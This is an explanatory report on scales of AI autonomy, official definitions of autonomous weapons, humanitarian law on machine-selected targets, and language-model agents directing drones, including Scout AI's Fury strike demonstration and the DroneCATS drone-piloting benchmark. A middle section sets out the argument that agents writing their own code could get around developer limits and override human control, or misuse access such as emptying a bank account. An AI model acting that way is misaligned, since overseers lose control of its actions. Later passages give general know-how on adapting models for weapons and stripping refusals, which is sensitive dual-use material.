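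The group therefore scores a system on human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. It uses "level of autonomy" to mean human independence alone, and the other two scores give it context. An ant and a robot vehicle could both get the maximum score for independence but differ greatly on the other two.

An evaluator can score independence by measuring how much of the mission time a person spends intervening and how much of the plan a person made in advance. On the group's 0-to-10 reference scale, remote control scores 0. At level 4, a person approves decisions and is busy with the machine 36% to 65% of the time. At level 7, the person sets strategic goals and is busy with it 6% to 35% of the time. At level 10, the share of time approaches zero.

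They propose measuring the difficulty of the environment by dividing the number of moves a robot could make by the number acceptable for its task. On a flat, open field every move is acceptable, so the result is 1. If only one move in ten is acceptable, the result is 10, and if none is, it is infinite. This ratio misses some difficulties, such as crossing a bridge barely wider than the robot, so they add a separate grade for how hard a correct move is to carry out.

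The axes do not combine well into one number. Scores of 5, 5 and 5 for mission, environment and independence add up to 15, as do scores of 2, 5 and 8, but the machines would be very different. The group agreed that a single index oversimplifies. As of 2007, the group had also left several scales undefined and had not settled how to separate the mission from the environment.

A delivery flight can be more or less autonomous, because an operator can supervise some of its tasks, such as taking off, navigating, avoiding obstacles and landing, and leave the rest to the machine. A contributor to eVTOL News, an aviation publication, rejects scales of autonomy on the ground that a system either performs a task alone or has supervision. That may be true of a single task, but not of a flight made up of several.

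### Two drones with the same score

The author assigned the scores below using Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales. They apply to the assumed designs in the second column, since real products vary. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target, then destroys the target, usually by crashing into it.

| System | Assumed design | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
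|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping assistant | Compares products and fills a basket; the user confirms payment | A.3 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.2 |
| Coding agent | Fixes a bug in a copy of the code; a programmer decides whether to use the change | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Delivery drone | Flies to an address, avoids obstacles and lowers a parcel; an operator steps in outside approved areas or weather | A.4 | E.4 | GC.3 | G.2 |
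| Loitering munition | Searches a set area, picks out a vehicle of a set type and dives on it; an operator can call it off before the dive | A.4 | E.4 | GC.3 | G.2 |

Some of these scores are debatable. Both drones get E.4 by analogy with Waymo's car, which acts physically among other people in ways that are hard to reverse. A stricter scorer might give the delivery drone E.3, because leaving a parcel on a doorstep is a minor change. If an operator had to approve every strike, the munition would drop to A.3. Its autonomy can also change in flight, because an operator who loses the radio link can no longer call it off.

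Each of these adjustments leaves out most of the difference between the two machines. Suppose each one's recognition software picks the wrong object. The delivery drone lowers a parcel into a neighbour's garden, and the munition kills the passengers of a bus. The munition destroys things when it works as intended, whereas a delivery drone can kill only when something has gone wrong, for example by falling on someone.

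The four dimensions describe how a system acts, but not what it is for or how bad its errors are. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link efficacy to risk, but they call it a loose proxy for an agent's causal power and say that a proper assessment must examine the sector where people use the system. Feng and colleagues' roles don't distinguish the drones either, because both operators could be approvers who step in only when needed.

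The munition would probably score higher under the NIST scheme, since adversaries and rules of engagement add to mission complexity, and jamming and decoys add to environmental complexity. These factors raise the score because they make the job harder, so a munition sent against an undefended truck on an open road might score lower than a delivery drone flying between tower blocks in a high wind. It's unclear whether the scheme covers loitering munitions, because Huang and colleagues' definition of an unmanned system includes unattended munitions but excludes missiles.

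How often a system fails is another separate question, with measures of its own. Lassiter and Bent give a common one for navigation:

SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *Sᵢ* × *ℓᵢ* / max(*pᵢ*, *ℓᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of trials, *Sᵢ* is 1 if trial *i* succeeds and 0 if it fails, *ℓᵢ* is the length of the shortest route, and *pᵢ* is the length of the route taken. A drone scores 0.5 if it reaches every address by routes twice as long as necessary, or if it takes the shortest route to half its addresses and never reaches the others. Every failed trial counts as 0, so dropping a parcel on a motorway lowers the score no more than dropping it in a hedge.

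### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that people face more risk as they give AI systems more control. They rank systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's output. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths that programmers have written, selects tools and their inputs, and decides which step to take next and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

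By "fully autonomous" they mean able to write and execute code beyond predefined constraints. Their argument against building such systems runs roughly as follows:

1. Each step up the ladder transfers some control from people to the system.
2. The models inside agents make mistakes and behave inconsistently on every rung.
3. With more control, the same mistakes do more damage. A false statement on the lowest rung can become a wrong choice of tool higher up, and then a chain of errors. Actions that look safe one by one can also combine into something harmful.
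4. Below the top rung, developers control which code the agent can reach and can, for example, block contact with outsiders. A system that creates its own code may get around such limits and override human control.
5. Some benefits, such as usefulness, also grow with autonomy. But agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk, and full autonomy adds no clear benefit.
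6. Developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents.

Premises 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. The evidence for premise 3 is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, sorted them under 14 values such as privacy and safety, and judged how increasing autonomy affects each value. This is a reasonable way to find out how harm might occur, but it does not show how often, and they did not compare accident rates.

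Premise 4 depends heavily on the words "beyond predefined constraints". The ladder omits them and defines the top rung as creating and running new code, which would include ordinary coding agents that work in a sealed test environment. With those words, the conclusion covers far fewer systems. Neither version of the conclusion covers the loitering munition in the table, because it writes no code, although Mitchell and colleagues discuss autonomous weapons as perhaps the most controversial autonomous systems.

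### Tired humans and high stakes

One could object that a narrow machine is sometimes safer than the person it replaces, and Mitchell and colleagues partly concede this. They note that hunger, mood and lack of sleep do not affect agents, and that robots can spare people dangerous work such as defusing bombs. Feng and colleagues add that when information is too complex for users to follow, users who intervene may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone.

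The objection undermines the general claim that ceding control increases risk, because a supervisor reduces risk only by preventing more harm than they cause, and an exhausted one may not. The objection is much weaker against the conclusion about fully autonomous agents, since a braking system or a bomb-disposal robot can work without help even if it cannot write new instructions for itself.

The stakes also matter. The expected harm from an action is *p* × *h*, where *p* is the chance of an error that nobody catches and *h* is the harm it causes. Suppose an unsupervised program misfiles one email in a hundred and each mistake costs €1, so the expected harm is one cent per email. A closely supervised controller in a chemical plant might let through only one error in 100,000 actions, but if each error costs €10 million, the expected harm is €100 per action. In this invented example, the supervised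 system is 10,000 times as risky, so ranking the two by autonomy would get their order of risk wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues' own example supports this objection. In 1980, they write, US computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the different warning systems and found the mistake. The incident is good evidence for keeping people involved in decisions about nuclear war. But the computers only issued a warning, which would put them near the bottom of the ladder, and the danger came from how people might have responded.

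Others who worry about autonomy make exceptions when the stakes are low. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and its behaviour is reliably aligned with what people want. Feng and colleagues think a level 5 agent may be justified in a closed environment. For example, an unsupervised AlphaGo could at worst lose a game.

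Mitchell and colleagues' best answer is that nobody can estimate *h* in advance for a system that can exceed its limits. The designer of a delivery drone can list most of the ways it might hurt someone. But as they point out, an agent given access to a bank account to buy small items could empty the account. An agent that writes its own code may reach systems that nobody considered when deciding how much freedom to give it. Their case is therefore strongest against agents that combine high autonomy and generality with wide access, and weakest against narrow machines, including some autonomous weapons.

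## What makes a weapon autonomous

Under most official definitions, a weapon is autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A loitering munition that searches an area, picks out a vehicle and dives on it is therefore autonomous, but a guided missile that flies towards a vehicle chosen by a soldier is not, even if its guidance is just as sophisticated. The weapon's shape, speed and type of software don't affect how it is classified.

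Military texts use "engage" to mean attack. They also distinguish a human in the loop, who must approve each action, from a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene. A weapon with a human on the loop can still be autonomous, because it attacks if that person does nothing.

### Three official definitions

The US Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. It reissued the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2023. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, as Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande report in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 wording probably still stands.

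The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in the laws of war, adopted its definition in 2021. A UN group of governmental experts adopted the newest text, its final report, on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that 128 countries support the common definition. The UN report is not a treaty, and governments still disagree about whether to negotiate one.

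| | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC | UN group of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Autonomous weapon system | Autonomous weapon system | Lethal autonomous weapon system |
| What it consists of | A weapon system | A weapon system | One or more weapons and technological components, "operating together" |
| Starting point | "once activated" | After a person activates or launches it | Not mentioned in the main sentence |
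| What the machine does | "select and engage targets" | "select and apply force to targets" | "identify, select, and engage a target with force" |
| What the human does not do | "without further intervention by an operator" | "without human intervention" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |

The UN column follows a draft that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as circulated on 3 September. The adopted sentence may differ slightly. In an automatic UN transcript, the group's chair quotes the words "is capable of" where the draft had "can", which means much the same.

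The US definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse these with semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The 2023 version of the directive shortened the 2012 version's "human operator" to "operator". Sari (2026) notes that this has no effect, because the directive defines an operator as a person. The change would matter if software could be the operator, because a weapon that attacked whenever an AI agent approved would then no longer count as autonomous.

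**"Lethal"** excludes fewer weapons from the UN definition than the word suggests. Under the group's December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a weapon still counted as lethal even if people could use it without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment. By then the chair had removed a separate definition of "lethal", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. An automatic United Nations transcript records a delegation arguing for "with lethal force" in the main sentence. The group settled on "with force", although the stricter phrase would have helped a government argue that a weapon built to destroy radars falls outside the definition.

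Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes "identify" as among the most debated words of 2025. If the definition covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets without a human, a government could keep a weapon out of the category by giving a soldier a token part in identification. The CCW group dropped the word in May 2025 and restored it that December, with a new clause to prevent this. Under the clause, a weapon remains autonomous even if a person has set the parameters of its targets. The ICRC (2026) called the characterisation in the July 2026 draft, which keeps "identify", "workable and principled".

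**"Select"** matters most, because a person can choose either a category of targets or particular ones. Shortly before the report was adopted, the chair put on record the group's understanding that a weapon is autonomous if people choose a category and the system determines which objects in it to attack. A "specific group of targets" means one that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves, such as a formation they have identified. An order to destroy any tank in a valley therefore describes an autonomous attack, while an order to destroy the six tanks an officer has just seen by the bridge does not. The distinction becomes harder to apply once those six tanks mix with others.

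The chair also said that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals to base it on a system's purpose or primary function. A government therefore cannot exempt a weapon from the characterisation by calling it defensive.

Bondar and Mande think all such definitions focus on the wrong object. They argue that the decision to kill is moving from the drone to the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets, so the US definition should cover any agent that can select and engage targets, including one that only commands other machines. The UN phrase "operating together" may already cover a network in which one drone finds a target, software assigns it and another drone strikes. But CSIS also proposes covering any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. This much broader definition could include software that only recommends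 targets, or even software that routes fuel trucks.

### From search to strike

Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that states spent two years debating which verbs to use without settling what target selection consists of. In practice, target selection is a series of decisions, and people make some of them for every weapon. The table divides the process into eight steps and applies them to Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that searches for and attacks radars.

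| Step | Where a person may be present | In Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide which kinds of object are lawful targets | Always a person | People classify active enemy air-defence radars as military objectives |
| 2. Describe them to the machine | A designer or operator builds a profile and sets how close a match must be | People assemble a library of radar signals |
| 3. Activate the weapon | A person chooses the area and the time | People launch it, with or without knowing where any radar is |
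| 4. Search | A person may watch the sensor feed | The weapon circles and listens for radar signals |
| 5. Identify | A person may check the image or signal | The weapon compares the signal with its library |
| 6. Select this object | A person may choose it, or approve the machine's choice | The weapon settles on the matching radar |
| 7. Strike | A person on the loop may call it off | The weapon dives, and aborts if the radar stops transmitting |
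| 8. Assess the result | Usually a person | People have to find out what it hit |

Whether the weapon is autonomous depends on step 6. If a person takes part only in steps 1 to 3, they have chosen a description of the target, and the machine finds an object that matches it.

Sari's second example is SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb. In one mode, it learns before the strike what certain types of target look like, then matches its camera image against them. SPICE-250 has to infer more than Harpy does, because a visual feature is only indirect evidence of what matters legally, which is whether the target is a military object. A radar signal from a known air-defence system is strong evidence of this, but the outline of a truck is much weaker evidence because armies and civilians may drive the same model.

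### Five hard cases

The verdicts in this table apply the wording of the two texts to typical designs.

| System | What picks the specific target | Directive 3000.09 | UN characterisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | The fuse | Outside: the directive does not apply to mines | Arguable |
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | The gun's computer | Autonomous, with a supervising operator | Autonomous |
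| Loitering munition such as Harpy | The weapon's sensor and software | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Drone flown by a pilot | The pilot | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Drone that a pilot aims and that homes in through jamming | The pilot, unless the software changes target | Semi-autonomous | Outside, if it can only follow the chosen object |

Mines are hard to classify because nobody decides when they explode, yet a simple pressure fuse hardly selects a target. It reacts the same way to a tank and a loaded bus. A mine with sensors that distinguish tanks from other vehicles fits the category of autonomous weapons better. It also meets the definition used by Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups, in which such weapons select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. The classification matters less than it might because, as Anews notes, the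 UN convention on conventional weapons already has a protocol that covers mines.

The close-in gun is an old and fairly uncontroversial autonomous weapon. US warships have carried one, Phalanx, since 1980. Its radar detects an incoming missile, and in automatic mode the gun fires at anything that meets criteria set by the crew. A sailor can stop it but has only seconds to do so. The directive exempts supervised weapons like this from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, provided they defend a crewed ship or base against sudden attacks and fire at objects, not people.

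The term "loitering munition" describes how a weapon flies, not who picks its target. Some models send video to an operator, who chooses a vehicle and orders the dive, while Harpy needs no such order. If one munition offers both modes, the UN test of capability seems to cover it even when the operator makes every choice. A software update could therefore make an ordinary weapon autonomous without changing the airframe.

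A piloted drone is the easiest case to classify. It may hold its position in the wind and navigate by itself, but the pilot finds the target and steers the drone into it.

Nobody can control a drone that homes in by itself during its last seconds, but the pilot has already chosen its target, as a soldier does before firing a missile that steers itself. Whether the drone counts as autonomous depends on what its software does when it loses sight of the target behind trees or smoke. If it flies on and crashes, or aborts, the pilot's choice still determines what it attacks. If it looks for the nearest similar vehicle, it has selected its own target. An inspector would have to test what the drone does after losing its target, because both designs would look the same in normal operation.

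### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine have a strong reason to build this last kind of drone. Bondar and Mande write that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, and that most of these drones need a continuous radio link to a pilot. Jamming, hills or distance can cut that link. Terminal guidance is software that takes over for the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone then tracks it with its own camera, so it can still hit the vehicle if the link is lost.

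In July 2025, Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits that let drones follow a target despite jamming. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine. Neither fact shows how many strikes relied on the software, or how often it chose a target. A typical mission still takes three to six people for each small attack drone, according to Bondar and Mande, and a commander decides whether to strike.

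Claims of fully autonomous attacks are much less certain. Bondar and Mande write both that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish on board a drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. A senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist in June 2026 that ten drones without human oversight had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. Nobody has publicly confirmed this, and an Al Jazeera report from May 2026 described humans as still in control of operations.

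Outsiders can seldom tell whether a weapon acted autonomously in a particular attack, and Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved. A video from the ground of a drone hitting a truck would look much the same whether the pilot steered the drone all the way, marked the truck and then lost the link, or sent the drone to a road and let it choose a target. The drone's logs and the pilot's recording could distinguish these cases, but the explosion may destroy the logs, and the army keeps the recording. Any count of autonomous attacks in this war is therefore unreliable and could be too high or too low.

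### Autonomous weapons that are not agents, and agents that are not weapons

The definitions of an autonomous weapon do not mention artificial intelligence. A mine with a magnetic fuse uses none, and Phalanx was in service long before modern machine learning. Harpy can work with a library of stored signals and needs no language model or training on examples. A ban on language models in weapons would not affect any of these three weapons.

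Some of these weapons are barely agents either. A mine acts only once, so it has no next action to choose. Harpy comes closer. It searches for a signal, compares what it finds, dives, and breaks off if the signal disappears, but a few fixed rules could produce all of this. A drone that planned its own search, changed its route when it met jamming and then picked a target would clearly be both an agent and an autonomous weapon.

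Many military agents do not control weapons. An agent might order spare parts, translate captured documents or revise a training schedule when an aircraft breaks down. Even if it works unsupervised for hours, it does not select or attack targets. Its mistakes can matter in war, for example if a unit runs out of fuel, but rules on autonomous weapons would not apply to it.

### Attacks on targets the operator has not seen

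The operator of an autonomous weapon chooses a description of the target, an area and a period of time. The specific object the weapon strikes, and when and where, then depend on what passes its sensor, so the operator may not know them in advance. This is true even when the weapon works perfectly, because a machine selects the target.

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, imposes three duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks:

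- **Distinction:** they may attack combatants and military objectives, but not civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** they may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precaution:** they must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians.

Distinction is difficult because a good match does not mean the same thing everywhere. Suppose, as an invented example, that a recognition system flags 99% of military trucks and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. If *b* is the share of trucks in the area that are military, the chance that a flagged truck is military is:

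0.99*b* / (0.99*b* + 0.01(1 − *b*))

On a track near the front where half the trucks are military, there is a 99% chance that a truck the weapon identifies as military is military. On a motorway where one truck in a hundred is military, the same weapon with the same test score would be right only 50% of the time, so half its strikes would hit civilian trucks. An operator who does not know where the attack will happen cannot know which figure applies.

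Proportionality depends even more on circumstances at the moment of the strike. A munition launched at noon might find a fuel truck on an empty road, or find it two hours later beside people queuing for water. The military advantage is similar in both cases, but the expected harm is greater in the second, and no one at the launch site can weigh harm against advantage in advance.

Sari breaks the verification needed for precaution into four tasks: gathering information about a target, judging how reliable that information is, deciding whether that type of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the particular object is of that type. People can decide before launch that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but they cannot confirm that the object a sensor will later detect is a launcher and not, in his example, an ice-cream van. A weapon that selects its own target has to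 confirm this after launch.

The ICRC draws a different conclusion. As Sari summarises its recent position, only people may judge whether an attack is lawful, and the attack begins when they activate the weapon. At that moment, they must therefore be satisfied that every strike it could make, across the whole area and period, would be lawful. To make this possible, the ICRC would strictly limit the types of target and the duration, area and situations of use. A munition circling over a town for two hours could not meet such limits, but a close-in gun on a ship in the open sea could, because almost anything approaching the ship at a missile's speed is a missile.

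Sari objects that the ICRC also wants attackers to keep checking information during an attack, which only the machine can do after activation. If people had to make every legal judgement beforehand, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw. He would let the machine do parts of the verification while people remain answerable for it. The machine could return control to a person when it cannot make a judgement, which slows the attack, or it could break off the attack. He accepts that current systems are widely thought to be unable to assess proportionality.

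Sari's legal argument is strong, but in practice the two positions allow fairly similar weapons. The ICRC would keep these weapons away from places where civilians are likely to be, and the cautious version of Sari's position would require them to withdraw when civilians appear. The ICRC's limits are safer in one respect, because they don't rely on the weapon's recognition software, which could mistake a bus full of people for a rocket launcher and so fail to stop the attack.

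Sari also relied on a clause in the June 2026 draft that required a weapon's critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The final report omits those requirements, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), although it affirms that the law requires human control and judgement. The group's chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

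## Why the same architecture can run an assistant or a weapon

The official definitions of an autonomous weapon concern what it does, not how engineers build it. They allow for a weapon with the same parts as the assistant that rebooked the flight to Lisbon. The argument that such a weapon is possible runs roughly as follows:

1. A language-model agent consists of a model, a loop that returns the result of each action to the model, and tools.
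2. The model is general, so people can use it to plan a journey or an attack.
3. The tools share a common interface, so a developer can replace an airline's booking page with a drone's flight controller and leave the model and the loop alone.
4. The goal, the tools and the permissions therefore decide whether the agent is an assistant or a weapon.

Premise 1 is true of the flight assistant but not of every agent or weapon. AlphaGo had no language model, and Harpy does not need one. The argument covers only weapons that their makers choose to build around a general-purpose model.

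The claim that the same architecture can run an assistant or a weapon may mean only that someone can build a weapon from the parts of an assistant. One successful demonstration could establish that. A stronger reading is that anyone who has a good assistant already has most of a good weapon, which requires evidence of how well the parts work in a weapon.

### The Fury demonstration

The main public example is Fury, software from the Californian start-up Scout AI. In February 2026, the company released a video in which Fury directed an unmanned ground vehicle and several drones against a target vehicle (Scout AI, 2026).

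According to TechSpot, which draws on reporting by the magazine WIRED, the system's largest model, with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), received an order, planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models with about 10 billion parameters. These smaller models ran on the ground vehicle and the drones, and sent commands to the software that drives or flies each machine. The ground vehicle drove to a set point and released the drones, one of which destroyed an unarmed truck with an explosive charge.

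The table sets this beside the flight trace. The right-hand column combines the two accounts.

| Rebooking the flight | Fury and the truck |
|---|---|
| The model receives the airline's email and the user's standing instructions | A commander gives an order through Scout AI's command software |
| The model requests the calendar and the user's preferences | Fury collects video and position data from the vehicles |
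| The model picks a free seat without asking the user | Fury writes a plan, and the commander approves it before the mission starts |
| The scaffold turns the model's request into a click on the airline's page | Fury gives each machine a task in plain language and writes instructions in the format its software accepts |
| The flight is full, so the model widens the search | One drone identifies the truck, so Fury redirects the other machines |
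| The scaffold blocks the payment until the user picks a flight | Software, not a person, clears a drone to set off its charge |
| The scaffold pays and submits the booking | The drone hits the truck and explodes |
| A confirmation code comes back | Fury produces a damage assessment |

If the accounts are accurate, they support the modest reading. In both columns, a model turns a goal in ordinary language into a series of requests, other software carries out those requests, and the results affect what the model does next.

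The human decision comes at a different point, however. The passenger confirmed the step that cost money, while Fury's commander approved a plan at the start. Scout AI says a human operator stayed "in the loop for supervision", whereas TechSpot reports that the strike happened without real-time human intervention. In an April funding announcement, Scout AI (2026) described what appears to be the same event as a "fully autonomous" strike mission. These descriptions are compatible if the commander approved the plan and then only watched, which would mean a human was on the loop during the strike rather than in it.

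Whether Fury acted as an autonomous weapon also depends on whether the order identified one particular truck or only a type of vehicle. Scout AI's release does not include the order's wording.

Most of the evidence comes from the company. Scout AI says that it used real hardware on realistic terrain, with no script, manual control or computer-generated images. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* names Scout AI as its source, and Flaherty's trade magazine article, in *Swarm control*, closely follows the company's description. Neither the release nor TechSpot's account mentions an independent observer, the number of attempts or a failure rate. A video of one success does not show how often the system fails. The company expected the system to need at least another year of development before deployment.

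### Exchanging the tools

Scout AI's account of how Fury controls unfamiliar machines is close to premise 3. Fury reads a vehicle's documentation and its list of accepted commands, then writes instructions in JSON, a standard text format for data. The vehicle keeps its own flight or driving software. New Atlas reports that this approach should let one commander direct drones from different manufacturers. The flight assistant uses its tools in much the same way.

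*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that an agent's tools can be swapped. The researchers, from NAVER Cloud, part of a South Korean internet company, built a test called DroneCATS in which a general-purpose model pilots a drone. When they moved from a simulator to a real drone, they kept the same instructions and agent software and replaced only the controller that carries out the model's requests. They could also change the target by changing a few words. The targets included an egg, an umbrella, a toy plane and a person in a military uniform, though the drone only had to reach each one.

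A model that can switch between tools may not use each of them well. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model, succeeded in 64% of simulated flights and 45% of real ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 46% and 30%. The scenes and targets also differed, so the change of controller does not explain the whole drop, but the common interface did not make the two settings equivalent.

A developer can describe a booking tool and a flight-control tool in the same format, but the flight-control tool requires much faster responses. A web page usually stays available while the model works out its next request, but a truck being followed from the air keeps moving, so the model must respond within a fraction of a second.

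### From words to movement

Unlike a text-only language model, a vision-language-action model can steer a machine using camera images. It turns the images and a written instruction into commands for the machine. As Flaherty explains, developers build one by fine-tuning a vision-language model, which already relates text to pictures. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, which in this case match plain-language instructions with video and with telemetry, the machine's record of its own position and movement. If many examples show a robot turning left when someone says "go round the barrel" and the barrel is on the right, the model learns to make that turn.

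The model's commands may set the speed of each motor many times a second, or they may only specify a point in the image while ordinary control software handles the flying. The second arrangement is easier to move between machines because the model depends less on how each one flies.

Scout AI has described Fury as both a vehicle controller and a coordinator. When the company emerged in April 2025, Defense One (2025) reported that it had designed Fury to issue motor commands in real time. The 2026 release describes a coordinator that leaves each vehicle's control software unchanged. Both descriptions could be true of different layers of the product, but a model that coordinates vehicles well may still control them poorly.

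### What a developer has to change

Premise 4 covers only the goal, the tools and the permissions. A developer probably has to change at least four other things to turn an assistant into a useful weapon.

**Training data.** A model trained on ordinary photographs may have had few examples of tanks under camouflage nets, filmed from above through smoke. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war to train AI for drones. This footage may not suit the next war, which could involve different vehicles and terrain. New Atlas retells a Second World War story about this problem, in which the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under tanks but used Soviet tanks for the training. The dogs' first use in combat ended disastrously.

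Companies train commercial assistants to refuse many requests to hurt people, but an army could not rely on a weapon that might refuse a lawful order halfway through a mission. According to TechSpot, Scout AI's chief executive, Colby Adcock, told WIRED that the company starts with models from large technology firms and retrains them for military work. The weapon's model therefore differs somewhat from the assistant's, and the retraining may affect its behaviour in unintended ways. Limits on force then have to come from something other than the model's refusals. The company's technology chief, Collin Otis, says the software operates under defined rules of engagement, but this claim, like Adcock's, comes from the company.

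**Onboard hardware.** An assistant can run in a data centre, but a drone that depends on one is useless when it loses its connection. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 GB of memory just to store its parameters, and one with 10 billion needs 20 GB. Park and colleagues say a model with 2 billion parameters fits in the memory of the Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots that has at most 16 GB. A 10-billion-parameter model like those on Fury's drones would need compression or a larger computer, which adds weight and drains the battery.

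Soldiers hide from drones, build decoys and jam radio links, while few websites try to hide from a travel assistant. Scout AI says Fury works when communications are poor, but there is no jamming or use of decoys in the accounts of the demonstration, so they provide no evidence for that claim.

One DroneCATS experiment gives an indirect idea of what jamming might do. A commanding model directed four simulated drones, each with its own pilot model, to find three signs, add up the numbers and fly to a matching sign. When the commander could keep sending orders, the team succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts. When it could give each drone only one order, at take-off, the team failed all ten. A simpler task, finding a car by its number plate, succeeded every time in both conditions. A team that loses contact with its planner may therefore still manage a simple search but fail at tasks that need a change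 of plan. The researchers were studying how to organise drones, not how to resist jamming, and each result comes from only ten attempts.

### Ten models as drone pilots

DroneCATS (Park et al., September 2026) tests whether a model can control a drone without another program making decisions for it. At each step, the model receives an image from the drone's camera, an instruction such as "go to the black SUV" and a list of its last five actions. It then chooses one of four actions: fly towards a point in the image, turn, pause to think, or declare that it has arrived. Ordinary software carries out the choice.

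In some tasks the drone could see the target from the start, and in others it had to search. The target either stayed still or moved. To succeed, the model had to declare arrival while the drone was close to the target and had it in view. "Close" meant within 5 metres outdoors and 2.5 metres indoors in the simulator, and within 1.5 metres in real flights.

The researchers tested ten models in 160 simulated flights each. Four were among the most capable models on sale, which customers access through a company's servers. Five were smaller models that anyone can download. The tenth was a version of one of those five, NVIDIA's 2-billion-parameter Cosmos3-Edge-2B, that the researchers had fine-tuned. They also had five of the models fly a real drone 20 times each, and had all ten command a group of four simulated drones 30 times each.

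| Model | Success as pilot, simulated | Seconds per decision | Success as pilot, real drone | Success as commander, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 64% | 3.5 | 45% | 93% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 58% | 2.0 | Not tested | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 1.4 | Not tested | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 2.9 | 30% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39% | 1.0 | Not tested | 53% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, fine-tuned | 31% | 0.6 | 55% | 3% |
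| Qwen3.5-9B | 21% | 1.4 | 10% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6% | 1.0 | Not tested | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0% | 0.8 | Not tested | 50% |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B, original | 0% | 0.6 | 0% | 33% |

The results partly support premise 2. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5 were not sold as drone pilots, but with a page of instructions each reached and recognised its target in about half of the simulated flights. General ability helped even more in the commander's role. Among the nine models without extra training, those that scored higher on general tests of image understanding tended to be better commanders, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean an identical order).

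The small models often failed because they did not follow instructions. Qwen3.5-9B came close enough to the target in 63% of its flights, nearly as often as the best models, but usually did not declare that it had arrived. Fine-tuning largely fixed this problem in Cosmos3-Edge-2B and raised its success rate from 0% to 31%.

The researchers built the fine-tuning data from about 3,600 pictures in public collections that record each pixel's distance from the camera. They used another model to label objects in the pictures, then applied simple rules to choose the correct action, such as flying towards an object that was far away. This produced 13,039 examples of drone actions and a larger number about judging distance. The fine-tuning needed no real drone flights and no images from the test.

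But the extra training made the model worse in another role, that of commander. Its success rate there fell from 33% to 3% because it usually gave all four drones the same order. Its scores on general image tests stayed about the same, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. A developer who adapts one model to several military jobs would have to test it in each one.

### The effect of slow decisions

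In real indoor flights with a small DJI Tello drone, the small fine-tuned model succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts, compared with 9 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 6 for Claude Opus 5, the two large models tested. Its lead over Gemini could easily be due to chance, and came entirely from moving targets, which the fine-tuned model reached in 5 of 10 attempts, Claude in 2 and Gemini in none. When the target stayed still, Gemini succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts, the fine-tuned model in 6 and Claude in 4.

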